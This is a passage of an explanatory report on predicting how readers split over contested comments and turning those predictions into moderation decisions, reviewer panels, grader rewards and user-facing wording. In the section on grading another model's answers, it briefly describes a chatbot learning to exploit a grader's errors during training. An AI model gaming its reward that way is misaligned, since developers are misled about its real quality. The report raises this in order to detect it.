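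Even the best result, a squared error of 0.076, corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Noise from having only ten labels per pair can account for at most a third of that squared error.

A more serious reservation is that no human supplied these labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced them while playing characters such as a technical specialist, a safety advocate and an everyday user. The results show that a model can learn to predict how another model's answers vary with its instructions. Li and colleagues did test their models on 1,000 pairs that three human experts had judged, and the best Gemma models agreed with the experts' majority about 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But agreement with the majority does not show that the models could predict how the experts split.

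A site may not need reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the labels are known and the model's probabilities are available, a developer can train directly on a proper score and avoid the random variation from sampling answers. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the model has to write its reasoning before giving the number.

### Steering a model without retraining it

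A language model passes each text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) changes that list at one layer. A small added component uses the list and the model's original scores for each label to calculate a correction, which it adds to the list. The remaining layers then turn the corrected list into a predicted split. Training adjusts only the added component, using proper scores to compare the predicted split with people's ratings.

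They tested this on 14 sets of judgments about subjects such as summary quality, chatbot conversations and who was in the wrong in real-life disputes. They measured error with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical splits and about 0.83 for splits with no label in common.

| Method, with a Qwen model | Average distance |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.565 |
| Temperature fitted to people's splits | 0.476 |
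| Best calibration map | 0.377 |
| Steering | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning on splits | 0.338 |

The best map provided 83% of the improvement that fine-tuning did, which supports the finding from the Instagram comments that correction should come first. Temperature scaling provided only 39%. The models had no training on the task, so they may have been biased towards particular grades as well as overconfident, and temperature scaling cannot correct that bias.

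Steering came closer to fine-tuning while training about 115,000 numbers instead of 10 million. Lyu and colleagues also calculated what the correction would be if the component were given people's ratings of the item it was judging. That correction reduced the distance to 0.179. A change at a single layer can therefore produce a much better split, but it is hard to work out from the text which change to make.

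For most sites, a map is a better choice than this method. The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, so a site cannot use it on a model it reaches only through a company's interface. A correction learned for one kind of judgment also transferred poorly to others, its advantage was mixed when there was little training data, and it sometimes made accurate predictions worse.

### How training goes wrong

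A model that cannot tell two kinds of comment apart will predict their average. Suppose 10% of readers would object to half of the jokes about refugees on a site, and 70% would object to the other half. If the model cannot distinguish the two halves, it gets the best Brier score by predicting 40% for every joke, although none of them divides readers 40–60. The model needs information that distinguishes the jokes, such as the conversation around them or a note on local slang, rather than more calibration.

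Models trained on splits also tend to predict some disagreement when everyone agrees. On the Instagram comments, their Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.32 to 0.34 when all five raters chose the same grade, but 0.06 to 0.07 when the raters split 3–2. Part of this gap may be due to raters agreeing by chance. If 60% of people would call a comment mild and 40% moderate, five random raters will all agree about 9% of the time, and only 4.1% of these comments were unanimous. A site can check whether the agreement was chance by showing its unanimous comments to five new people. If they agree too, the model overestimates disagreement, and the site should be wary of reporting "15% would disagree" about a plain threat.

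Simulated raters are cheap, but a model trained on their labels inherits their faults. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research in which splits produced by language models only partly matched human disagreement. Test labels from the same simulation hide this problem, so it appears only when people label the test comments. One compromise is to train on simulated labels first and then on human ones. *Conversational Voice Aesthetic Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Listeners* (2026) found that this worked better than either kind of label alone for describing how voices sound.

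The rater population can also change after training. If former refugees were 5% of the raters when the site collected its labels and are 20% of its readers now, the correct figure for the bike-lock comment has moved from 32.5% to 40%. A new temperature would shift every prediction, including those about parking, where the two groups may agree. A site can detect this problem when recent labels differ from the predictions in the same direction on one topic and match them elsewhere. The Instagram comments carry the same risk because they date from 2013 to 2015 and were graded by crowd workers. A site should not use a map fitted to them on today's comments without new labels.

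### A procedure for a site

1. Choose the population and the question. Set aside a random sample of recent comments for the final test and collect at least two labels for each from that population, since a single label gives no way to estimate the noise floor.
2. Collect one label each for as many other comments as the budget allows. Use people, and keep a record of which group each rater belongs to.
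3. Take the probabilities from the model the site already has and fit a temperature to the individual labels. Then fit a map. Keep the map only if it gives a better Brier score on comments that played no part in fitting it.
4. On the test sample, compare the result with always stating the average split and with the noise floor. If the corrected model is good enough for its purpose, stop here.
5. If it is not, train on the individual labels or on splits, then fit a new temperature or map to the trained model. Compare it with the corrected old model, because comparing it with the uncorrected one will exaggerate the benefit.
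6. Consider reinforcement learning if the site wants a written explanation with each percentage, and steering if it runs its own language model and cannot afford to fine-tune it.
7. Check the predictions separately for unanimous comments, for each group whose split the site will report, and for the topics that matter most to it.
8. Label a fresh sample every few months, and whenever the rule, the model or the readership changes. Refit the correction first, and retrain only if the errors remain.

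## Turning a predicted split into a moderation decision

A site that correctly predicts that 40% of readers would object to the bike-lock comment still has to leave it up or take it down, or pay a moderator to decide.

A cost rule makes the choice explicit. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, uses one with three costs, where *p* is the share of people who would call the comment a violation:

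- Leaving the comment up costs 5*p*.
- Removing it costs 1 − *p*.
- Escalating it costs 0.5.

The site counts wrongly removing a comment as one unit of harm, wrongly leaving one up as five units, and a moderator's review as half a unit. It then chooses the option with the lowest expected harm.

| Share who object | Leave up | Remove | Escalate | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Leave up |
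| 17% (1/6) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | Escalate |
| 40% (the bike-lock comment) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Escalate |
| 60% | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Remove |

Escalating a comment for review reduces expected loss only when both automatic actions have an expected loss above 0.5, which happens when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5. The reduction is largest, at 0.33, when the two actions have equal expected losses (5*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/6). It is only 0.10 for the bike-lock comment and zero for a comment that divides people 50–50.

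With these losses, the 50–50 comment is an easy decision because the expected loss is 2.5 for leaving it up and 0.5 for removing it. The most divisive comments are the best ones to escalate only if both mistakes are equally bad. If each mistake had a loss of 1 and a review had a loss of 0.3, escalation would reduce the expected loss for splits between 30–70 and 70–30, and would reduce it most at 50–50.

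How bad the site considers each mistake also determines a threshold. With no moderators available, the site should remove any comment that more than 1/6 of people would object to. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. For the refugee support forum, with a threshold of 0.3, wrongly leaving a comment up is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as wrongly removing one. For the political forum, with a threshold of 0.6, it is two thirds as bad. People who find it hard to say how much worse one mistake is than the other can pick a threshold and check whether they accept the ratio it implies.

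### A share of people is not a chance of error

The rule treats 40% of people objecting as a 40% chance that the comment is a violation. That would make sense for an unfamiliar slang word, whose meaning someone can look up, but no later discovery could settle whether the bike-lock comment is a violation. Yadav acknowledges that using the share this way is a modelling choice, and that the resulting costs reflect the judgments of a particular group of raters.

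The rule could instead count disappointed people. Leaving the comment up disappoints 40% of readers and removing it disappoints 60%, with each objector's disappointment counting five times as much. Under this rule, escalation helps only if the moderator knows something the model doesn't or has the authority to settle the question. Otherwise, the moderator's decision disappoints the same people as the same automatic action would have, and the site has also paid for a review. Yadav assumes that the human decision is authoritative and adds no further penalty for it.

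The choice of population can also change the action. Among all readers, 40% object to the bike-lock comment, so the site escalates it. If the site counted only former refugees, 80% of whom object, the expected loss from removal would be 0.2 and the site would remove the comment without review.

Prediction errors can have the same effect. If the model overestimates the share by just over 10 percentage points, the bike-lock comment moves from escalation to removal. Many of the models tested on contested comments are off by more than that.

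### Confidence and disagreement

Sites usually rank comments for escalation by the model's confidence. Yadav tested how well this works with a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, which the paper calls System One without naming the vendor. The model costs $0.000025 per comment, so a platform could run it on every post. In a test on 56 comments, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of 13 of 14 leading language models, though a test that small could detect only large differences.

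The main test used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. Yadav chose about 25,000 of them at random and took most of the rest from a sample that deliberately overrepresented contested comments.

The model's confidence did not predict human disagreement. Yadav counted the quarter of comments with the most disagreement as contested, and using low confidence to identify them gave an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The model gave "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" a 96% probability of being toxic, but only 59% of raters called it toxic. Among the randomly chosen comments that the model rated about 97% likely to be toxic, an average of 49% of raters agreed.

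Yadav addressed this by asking more questions, which cost almost nothing with this model. Each request also asked whether the comment was severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. Yadav used entropy to measure how undecided the model was on each of these six questions. Entropy is 1 for a probability of 50% and 0 for a probability of 0% or 100%. The comment's disagreement score was the average entropy across the six questions.

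Suppose the model gives the bike-lock comment a 5% chance of being toxic, so it appears confident. It gives "insulting" 40%, "identity attack" 50% and the other four questions 2% each. The entropies are 0.97, 1.00 and 0.14 for each of the other four, which average 0.42. A remark about the weather that gets 2% on every question would average 0.14, so the bike-lock comment would rank well above it.

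This score identified contested comments with an AUROC of 0.75, but the remedy failed in other tests:

- Questions about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person gave an AUROC of only 0.52, although these seem likely causes of disagreement. The small number of questions was not the reason, because every set of three from the original six did better.
- On 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset, the original six questions also scored 0.52.
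- On 435 comments that several models had scored, System One improved only from 0.56 to 0.61. Perspective, which had been trained on Civil Comments, got worse, falling from 0.75 to 0.68.

The six questions may have worked on Civil Comments because they match categories that its raters had also labelled. Some of the success may also come from easy cases, since a comment with no hint of any of the six problems is usually harmless and few people will object to it. The local news site would need to write and test questions that match its own readers' disagreements, such as "Does this hint that a group commits crimes?"

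### When the goal is to reduce cost

The ranking reversed when Yadav used the two signals to reduce cost. The next table compares the signals using the costs of 5, 1 and 0.5. The cost figure is the area under the curve of cost against the share of comments decided automatically.

| How the site chooses comments to escalate | AUROC for contested comments (higher is better) | Cost (lower is better) |
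|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the main answer | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Disagreement score from six questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| At random | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Best possible choice for reducing cost | – | 0.417 |

Confidence achieved about a third of the possible saving, while the disagreement score did barely better than chance. This fits the Instagram test, in which a model's confidence was as useful for avoiding wrong verdicts as knowing how the raters had split.

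Using confidence to choose which comments to escalate worked partly by luck, because System One overestimates toxicity. When it gives a probability of 50%, only about 24% of raters object. The comments with the least confident predictions are therefore fairly close to a 1/6 objection rate, where escalation reduces loss the most. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, escalating the comments closest to 50% was worse than choosing at random, with a loss of 0.554.

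A site with calibrated predictions doesn't have to rely on this luck. It can rank comments by the loss from the less harmful automatic action, which is the smaller of 5*p* and 1 − *p*. This ranking gave a loss of 0.505 in Yadav's test, almost the same as raw confidence, and it should keep working if the site changes its model or how it weighs the two errors. Yadav also tried 15 combinations of error weights. Confidence did better than the disagreement score in 12 of them and did worse only when wrongly leaving a comment up was just twice as bad as wrongly removing it.

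### Two reasons to escalate

A site may escalate a comment because the automatic action is likely to be a serious mistake, or because the comment needs a value judgment from people entitled to make it. The comments escalated for the first reason can be quite different from those escalated for the second.

Suppose only 17% of readers would call a comment a threat. A mistake could still be serious, and a moderator who checks the conversation can probably find out whether the two users are joking. Another comment might divide readers 55–45 over whether it mocks a religion or its believers. Under the cost rule, the site would remove it automatically, because removal costs 0.45 and a review costs 0.50. No fact would settle the disagreement, but the site may well think it is worth an extra 0.05 to have someone accountable make the decision and give a reason.

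The site could therefore add a second rule, such as escalating any comment with a predicted split between 35% and 65%. The site should publish the range it chooses and apply it only where the written rule leaves the question open.

The two kinds of case also need different reviewers. Any trained moderator can check the context of a possible threat. A value judgment should go to people whose authority the community has reason to accept, such as the people who wrote the rule or a panel that includes those affected. Meta's most prominent example is the Oversight Board, whose *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes it as an independent body of 21 human rights experts that examines how the company's automated systems enforce its policies. Such a body can hear only a few cases, so its decisions have to guide many others. Similarly, once a small site's panel has ruled on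 a joke hinting that refugees steal, moderators and models can apply that ruling to similar jokes.

### Sending contested cases to a panel

Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, designed a system that sends contested cases to several moderators. It adds panel votes to the queue in which Reddit's volunteer moderators handle reported comments:

1. A language model reads a comment together with an ID for one moderator and predicts that moderator's decision. It repeats this for everyone on the team.
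2. The system calculates the chance that two randomly chosen moderators would disagree. If it predicts that 40% of the team would remove the comment, the chance is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5.
3. It recommends a panel if it predicts that less than 70% of the team would agree. It also does so if a moderator makes a decision that it predicts at least 80% of the team would oppose.
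4. If a moderator starts a panel, the case stays in the queue until enough people have voted. Nobody sees the other votes before casting their own, and the majority decides.

Moderation logs usually contain one decision per comment, so there is no split for a model to learn from. But if the log records who made each decision, the model can learn how strict each moderator is, predict each one's decision separately, and use those predictions to estimate how the whole team would divide.

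Koshy and colleagues tested this with existing human labels. They used one person's label as the initial decision. To simulate a panel, they added a second person's label and, if the two differed, a third to break the tie. They then checked how often the result matched the majority of all the raters.

On the Kumar dataset of toxicity ratings, sending just over 30% of comments to panels worked about as well as sending all of them. The share needed was about 60% in a more realistic test, where 34 crowd workers applied a rule against rudeness and hostility from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community for debating opinions. The model, trained on 3,280 comments with one label each, predicted with 62% accuracy which of 200 new comments would divide people. Human raters were equally accurate.

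These results came from starting a panel when the initial decision differed from the predicted majority. Choosing the comments with the most predicted disagreement uncovered more disagreements than choosing at random, but it didn't make decisions more consistent, because a panel adds little when a team is closely divided. When a team divides 60–40, one random moderator matches the majority 60% of the time and a panel of three matches it 65% of the time. When it divides 80–20, a panel raises the figure from 80% to 90%. A panel of three helps most at a split of about 79–21, so here too the most divisive cases don't benefit most from an extra review.

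But besides matching the majority, a panel can expose disagreements. The team can then discuss the rule and rewrite it, which may prevent many later conflicts. The simulations could not measure this benefit.

### What moderators thought of panels

Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight Reddit moderators about the idea before building the system. Six thought it could expose disagreements nobody had noticed, and one pointed out that moderators rarely learn about each other's decisions. Four thought it would help train new moderators, who could act more confidently if they knew a panel would catch their mistakes.

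Five people raised concerns about workload, and three about delay. One said an answer that takes three days hardly matters because the post is gone by then. Another suggested letting the first decision take effect and using the panel to reverse it on appeal. A moderator with a full-time job and a child doubted that building consensus was worth the effort.

Six moderators, five of them from the first interviews, then tried the finished system for about 20 minutes each. They acted as new moderators of r/ChangeMyView and thought aloud while judging real reported comments. This time the model was trained on the community's moderation log, and it matched the moderators' decisions on 75% of the test comments.

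All six moderators started panels when they were unsure. One couldn't decide whether calling another user a Marxist was an insult. Five would consider a panel when the model's predictions differed from their own decision, but only two mentioned starting one because the model predicted a split. Four used agreement with the model as a reason not to start a panel. That saves work but could hide a disagreement if the model and the moderator share a blind spot.

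The study shows that moderators can understand and use such a system, but a test queue with six people can't show how it would affect a real community over months. The moderation log could also bias the model, because moderators choose which cases to take. A moderator who handles only obvious insults will look stricter than they are.

### A disagreement threshold that moderators can adjust

Conformal prediction can also help decide which content people should review. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) uses it to trigger a review for either of two reasons.

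A comment goes to a moderator if the model can't rule out either label. The method treats the majority's label as correct and checks how much probability the model gave it on a set of labelled comments. It then picks a cut-off that this probability reached 90% of the time. Suppose the cut-off is 30%. If the model gives a new comment 10% for "toxic" and 90% for "not toxic", only "not toxic" passes and the site can use it. If it gives 40% and 60%, both labels pass and a moderator reviews the comment.

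A comment also goes to review if raters might disagree too much about it. The model predicts a disagreement score, 1 − 2 × |*s* − 0.5|, where *s* is the share of raters who call the comment toxic. The score is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.8 for a 40–60 split and 1 for a 50–50 split. The method adds a margin around the prediction that is wide enough to include the actual score for about 90% of comments. If the top of that range reaches a threshold, the comment goes to review. Moderators set this threshold and can raise it when the queue is too long, or lower it for a topic that needs more care.

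The weakness is that the margin is wide. For the simplest version of the method, the range covered about 0.64 of the 0-to-1 scale, or 0.32 on each side of the prediction. If moderators set the threshold at 0.7 to see comments on which at least 35% of people dissent, any comment with a predicted score of 0.38 or more would go to review, even though that score means a split of only 19–81.

Villate-Castillo and colleagues tested the system on 38,855 comments, each with at least ten raters. In most versions, a threshold low enough to catch 85% of the contested comments also flagged 55% to 65% of the uncontested ones. One version caught 95% while flagging about 40% of the uncontested comments, but that result is hard to trust because its flags had the weakest correlation with actual disagreement.

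These rates would overwhelm moderators at an ordinary site. Suppose the site gets 1,000 comments a day, of which 100 are contested. Flagging 85 of those and 56% of the other 900 would send moderators 589 comments, only 14% of them contested. Sending comments for review because their labels were uncertain was more efficient. In the best versions, the model's label would have been wrong for about 41% of those comments.

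The 90% guarantee is an average over all comments, so the method can be right much less often on the contested ones. It holds only while new comments resemble the labelled ones. Because it concerns the majority label, a site can't use it to judge whether the people who disagree have good reasons.

### Workload and delay

If there are more comments to escalate than moderators can review, the site can assign a higher cost to each review until the queue is short enough. With the other costs unchanged, escalation is the best choice when *p* is between a fifth of the review cost and one minus the review cost, so raising the review cost narrows the range of comments that moderators see.

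| Cost of a review | Comments to escalate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% to 50% object |
| 0.6 | 12% to 40% object |
| 0.7 | 14% to 30% object |
| 0.8 | 16% to 20% object |

As reviews become scarcer, the range shrinks towards 1/6, and the comments that divide people most fall outside it first. Once the penalty for a review reaches 0.7, the site removes the bike-lock comment automatically. A site that wants people to make value judgments therefore has to reserve some of their time for this, or possible threats and other urgent cases will use all of it.

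The site also has to decide what happens to a comment while it is under review. Most of the people who read a comment on a news story may do so within a day, so a decision that takes three days has little effect on them. A site can hide a possible threat until someone has checked it, because a few hours' delay does little harm if the comment turns out to be a joke. It can leave the bike-lock comment up while the panel decides, and use the decision mainly to settle what the rule means.

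### Who is left to review

Escalation requires human reviewers, and Meta is reducing their number. The company cut 8,000 jobs in May 2026, including some in the teams that deal with abuse and disinformation, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. It plans to have language models do more than 90% of the reviewing for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising a Financial Times report.

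In November, according to Harrison Dupré, employees told the Guardian that the remaining "skeleton teams" sometimes had only half or two thirds of their former staff. They said that the AI handles nuance worst in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected. One employee said that even people who know someone at Meta have trouble reaching anyone who can help with a nuanced case.

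Meta disputes this account. Besides the 13% reduction in mistakes, it reports that the new systems found 10% more violations than humans did. Meta said in March that it would introduce them only where they consistently outperformed its current methods, and that people would still make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

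Both accounts could be true, because an average can hide worse performance on contested posts. Suppose human reviewers made 100 mistakes, 80 on clear cases and 20 on contested ones. If the AI made 57 mistakes on the clear cases and 30 on the contested ones, it would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on contested posts. Meta's published figures don't separate clear cases from contested ones. Its examples of decisions for people to make are cases where a mistake would have serious consequences, so they don't show who will make the value judgments about ordinary posts.

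According to The Decoder, Meta's models learn from reviewers' past decisions. Cutting reviewers also leaves fewer new decisions to show how people disagree about new slang or a new conflict. A platform can partly make up for this by having several people independently judge a random sample of posts every month, including posts its AI is confident about.

Keeping a few people in the process doesn't guarantee them any real influence. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews research on human involvement in moderation and identifies 14 factors that affect whether it is meaningful. A moderator who has ten seconds per case and no power to change a rule is hardly making a value judgment when approving an automatic decision.

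### Grading another model's answers

AI systems also judge the answers of other AI systems. A developer may use such a grader to compare chatbots, filter training text or reward a chatbot during training. These uses don't require a decision to keep or remove a post, so the grader can often report the whole predicted split and let the developer decide how to use it.

Suppose a developer compares three chatbots on 100 answers each.

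| Chatbot | How people judge its answers | Answers that pass a majority verdict | Average share who accept an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% of people accept each answer | 100% | 60% |
| B | Everyone accepts 60 answers and nobody accepts the other 40 | 60% | 60% |
| C | 95% of people accept each answer | 100% | 95% |

A looks as good as C if the developer sees only verdicts, and the same as B if the developer sees only averages, even though B has 40 answers that need fixing and A has 100 that people disagree about. The developer should therefore keep the split for each answer and report how many answers are contested.

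The difference matters more when the grade is used as a reward in training. Suppose a chatbot is learning to write jokes for the local news site and produces the bike-lock comment, which 60% of readers would accept. A grader that returns the majority verdict gives it a reward of 1, the same as a joke that 95% would accept, so the reward doesn't favor the less divisive joke. If the reward is the share of readers who accept the joke, the two jokes get 0.60 and 0.95. A grader that answered like one randomly chosen reader would give the same rewards on average, but with much more random variation.

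Rewarding the chatbot for the overall share of readers who would accept a joke teaches it to please the largest group. Suppose 20% of the site's readers are former refugees, and only 20% of them would accept one joke, while all other readers would accept it. The overall share is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 100% = 84%. Another joke that 80% of each group would accept scores only 80%, so training favours the joke that most former refugees reject. If the reward were the lowest share in any group, the first joke would score 20% and the second 80%. That protects the smaller group but comes close to giving it a veto over jokes that other readers accept.

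A reward based on acceptance can also teach a chatbot to give bland answers to questions people disagree about. It is the wrong reward for factual questions, where the grader should check answers against evidence.

If a developer filtering training text weighed errors the same way as for comments, it would delete any text that more than 1/6 of people would object to. That could remove a lot of text that most people accept, including reclaimed slurs and frank discussions of prejudice. Unlike commenters, who can appeal when a site removes their comment, the writers of deleted training text will probably never know it was deleted. The developer could keep contested text, labeled with its predicted split, and ask people to review a sample of what the filter deletes.

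A grader's errors also do more damage in training than in a one-off comparison, because training reinforces any answer that scores highly, including those the grader overrates. Suppose the share of people predicted to accept the chatbot's jokes rises from 70% to 90% during training. The developer should ask people to judge the new jokes. If only 70% accept them, the chatbot has learned to exploit the grader's errors.

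## What to show moderators and users

If a panel of moderators leaves the bike-lock comment up, the local news site still has to decide whom to tell that about 40% of readers would call it a violation, and how to word the message. Wording that helps a moderator may confuse the person who wrote the comment or hurt the person who reported it.

### Five ways to word the same result

| Wording | What it offers | How it can mislead |
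|---|---|---|
| "40% of readers would say this violates the rule." | A claim that a survey can check | People may read 40% as the AI's confidence, or as a measure of how bad the comment is |
| "About 4 in 10 reviewers would remove this." | A count of people, which is easy to picture | It describes different people and a different question |
| "About 8 in 10 readers who came here as refugees would say it violates the rule, and 3 in 10 other readers." | Who objects | It may make the dispute look like a contest between two groups |
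| "Some readers see a hint that refugees steal. Others see a tasteless joke that the rule allows." | Reasons | Without shares, a 95–5 split would sound the same |
| "Does not violate the rule. About 4 in 10 readers would disagree." | The decision as well as the dissent | People may think the site just counted votes |

The second wording changes the claim, because the site asked readers only whether the comment breaks a rule, and someone may think a comment breaks a rule but deserves only a warning. "About 4 in 10 readers would say this breaks the rule" keeps the original meaning and is probably the safest default, because a count of people is hard to mistake for the model's confidence.

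"4 in 10 would object" and "6 in 10 would allow it" state the same fact but draw attention to opposite sides. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, call this equivalence framing, in which people may interpret logically equal wordings differently. The site can avoid favouring one side by giving both figures.

A site that shows the expected share of readers who would say a post breaks a rule should make clear that the share is a prediction. If the model usually comes within 10 points of the true share, the site could write, "Our model predicts that between 3 and 5 in 10 readers would say this breaks the rule." Some people will misunderstand this, because the share reflects disagreement among readers while the range reflects the model's error. If the model often misses by 20 points or more, the site should drop the number and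 say only that readers would probably disagree.

### What each reader needs

A moderator needs the full rule, the conversation around the comment and the main reasons on each side. The predicted disagreement can help them decide whether to ask for a panel or tell the rule's author about a gap in it. It doesn't establish which decision is right, so the screen should also show whose judgments the model predicts and what question those people answered.

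When a site removes someone's post, that person needs a reason they can dispute. Suppose the refugee support forum, which has a stricter rule and a threshold of 30%, removed the bike-lock comment. Its notice could read: "We removed your comment because it hints that refugees steal bicycles, and our rule covers hints. Software flagged the comment and a moderator made the decision. You can appeal and tell us about any context we missed." The forum can put the split and the threshold on a linked page.

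The person who reported the comment on the news site wants to know whether anyone looked at it and why it is still there. "6 in 10 readers disagree with you" answers neither question. A better reply would be: "A panel reviewed the comment you reported and left it up, because our rule doesn't mention hints. Many readers saw it as you did, and we have asked the people who write the rule to reconsider it."

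A user who asks a chatbot "Is this offensive?" may be about to post the joke, and needs to know how it could hurt people and how the intended audience might react. Or the user may be a refugee who has just read the joke and may want to know whether the hint is really there. A percentage would be a cold answer to the refugee. In both cases, the chatbot should explain the hint before giving any figures, and it will rarely have reliable figures for the right audience.

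### How people react to disagreement

Most research on reactions to disagreement concerns factual claims. In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found that people generally prefer two sources that give the same vague message to two that contradict each other, even if the information is equivalent, and that they find the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that disagreement makes people suspicious of the sources, and that anyone who hears two opposing claims has to disagree with at least one of them. But when the possible outcome was bad, people were almost evenly divided between preferring conflict and preferring vagueness.

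Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025), in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, measured how much credibility sources lose by disagreeing. In one experiment, 100 people read predictions from two bloggers about a medicine, a gamble, a share price and a pair of headphones. For half the participants, both bloggers gave a range of 30% to 70%, while for the others, one blogger said 30% and the other said 70%. The bloggers' average credibility was 41 out of 100 when both gave the range and 24 when they disagreed. People treated the range as about as good as a definite 45% chance, and the conflicting estimates as about as good as a definite 38% chance.

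In a second experiment, however, 36% of participants found conflicting sources at least as credible as vague ones, and these people tended to be more trusting generally. A third experiment tested whether it helped to tell people that both sources were doctors. People who learned this along with the conflicting estimates still rated the sources less credible than vague ones, at 49 against 54. People who learned it afterwards raised their rating from 39 to 55, which removed the gap. But this group answered the same question twice, with one new fact in between, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected.

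A site should therefore say who its raters are, perhaps after the reader has seen the split. How it describes them can affect how much readers trust them. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports that people trusted a dissenting scientist much less if his or her expertise was unrelated to the claim, and somewhat less if he or she had a vested interest. If the raters are described as former refugees, some readers may see them as the people who know most about demeaning remarks, while others may dismiss them as an interested party.

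A site usually shows one wording at a time, which may weaken the effect. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* found a strong aversion to conflict when people chose directly between a vague gamble and a conflicting one, but people treated the two alike when comparing either with a smaller certain reward. Zhu and colleagues did find a difference when each person saw only one version, but their questions about credibility may have drawn attention to the disagreement.

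Reviews of research on science communication suggest that communicating uncertainty usually does little harm. Gustafson and Rice examined 68 experiments with almost 39,000 participants and found that disagreement among experts or evidence accounted for most of the negative effects. They conclude that ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, although their table includes an older study in which a range lowered ratings of expertise. They list 17 publications in which disagreement had negative effects. In five of these, the only negative effect was that people thought experts were less certain, which may just mean they understood the message.

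*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined results from 43 articles. Disagreement made attitudes less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations and had no effect on credibility. At that effect size, a random person who saw the disagreement would have a less favourable attitude than a random person who didn't about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no effect. Numerical uncertainty lowered attitudes by 0.15 standard deviations, so numbers may not be as harmless as Gustafson and Rice concluded. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found no overall effect on trust across 28 studies, 23 of which had null results. Most of those studies used made-up communicators.

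A predicted split expresses disagreement as a number, so it belongs to two of the categories in these reviews. The closest experiment is probably one that Gustafson and Rice describe, in which Aklin and Urpelainen told people that different shares of experts, such as 60%, 80% or 98%, agreed about an environmental policy. Greater agreement increased support among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among those who didn't, possibly because it made them suspect collusion. A user who distrusts the local news site might likewise take "95% of readers would object" as proof that the site is biased.

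Even this experiment may be a poor guide to value judgments. When sources conflict about a medicine, at least one must be wrong, but people may expect their neighbours to disagree about a joke. The prediction also comes from an AI, and some people trust AI more than others do, so one wording is unlikely to reassure everyone. *Assessing and Refining ChatGPT's Performance in Identifying Targeting and Inappropriate Language* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2025) summarises research by Molina and Sundar which found that conservatives and people with little trust in others were more likely to see AI moderators as accurate and objective. People who feared AI or had technical expertise were more likely to doubt that it could make nuanced judgments.

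### Whether moderators follow the number

Moderators who see a prediction before judging a comment may shift their own judgment towards it. Several experiments suggest that people respond more to agreement than to disagreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed an AI's advice more when they saw that its components agreed. Seeing the components disagree didn't change their decisions, although disagreement was a useful sign that the AI might be wrong. This may be because the interface showed the disagreement without explaining what it meant.

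In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made a decision, saw advice from a panel of AIs, and decided again. Disagreement within the panel could make them less likely to follow its majority, but it did not reliably make their decisions more accurate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that people were more likely to ignore good advice when two AI helpers disagreed.

Anchoring may therefore be most dangerous when predictions are lopsided. A moderator who sees "98% would allow this" may accept it without thinking, whereas "40% would object" gives them no obvious answer to copy. Language models often predict near-agreement where people are divided, so some of those 98% figures will be wrong.

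Detailed reasons can also sway people. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) compared brief and detailed AI explanations in a news-labelling task. The odds that people would change their answer were 3.2 times as high after a detailed explanation as after a brief one (plausible range 1.4 to 7.5). If 10% of answers changed after a brief explanation, about 26% would change after a detailed one. The estimate is imprecise, but it is a good reason to give both sides of a dispute equal space.

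Some moderators will need more protection from anchoring than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who liked AI less corrected more of the errors in its suggested labels. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

If moderators shift their judgments towards a model's prediction, they may also erase the evidence of disagreement that future models need. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) tested this with 18 volunteers, who marked events in surveillance-style videos and labelled them, for example as "normal" or "abnormal". Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five with an AI's suggestions, which they could edit, for a total of 180 sessions on 30 videos.

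| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per video | 190 seconds | 146 seconds |
| Agreement between pairs of people | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Variety of event labels (entropy) | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Variety of normal/abnormal labels (entropy) | 0.64 | 0.60 |

With AI suggestions, people worked 23% faster and agreed with each other more, mainly about when events started and ended. The variety of labels barely changed. People accepted only 24% of the suggestions unchanged and reversed the normal/abnormal label on 32%, so they weren't simply copying the AI. But they never deleted a suggestion, and may have adjusted the AI's version of events instead of forming their own.

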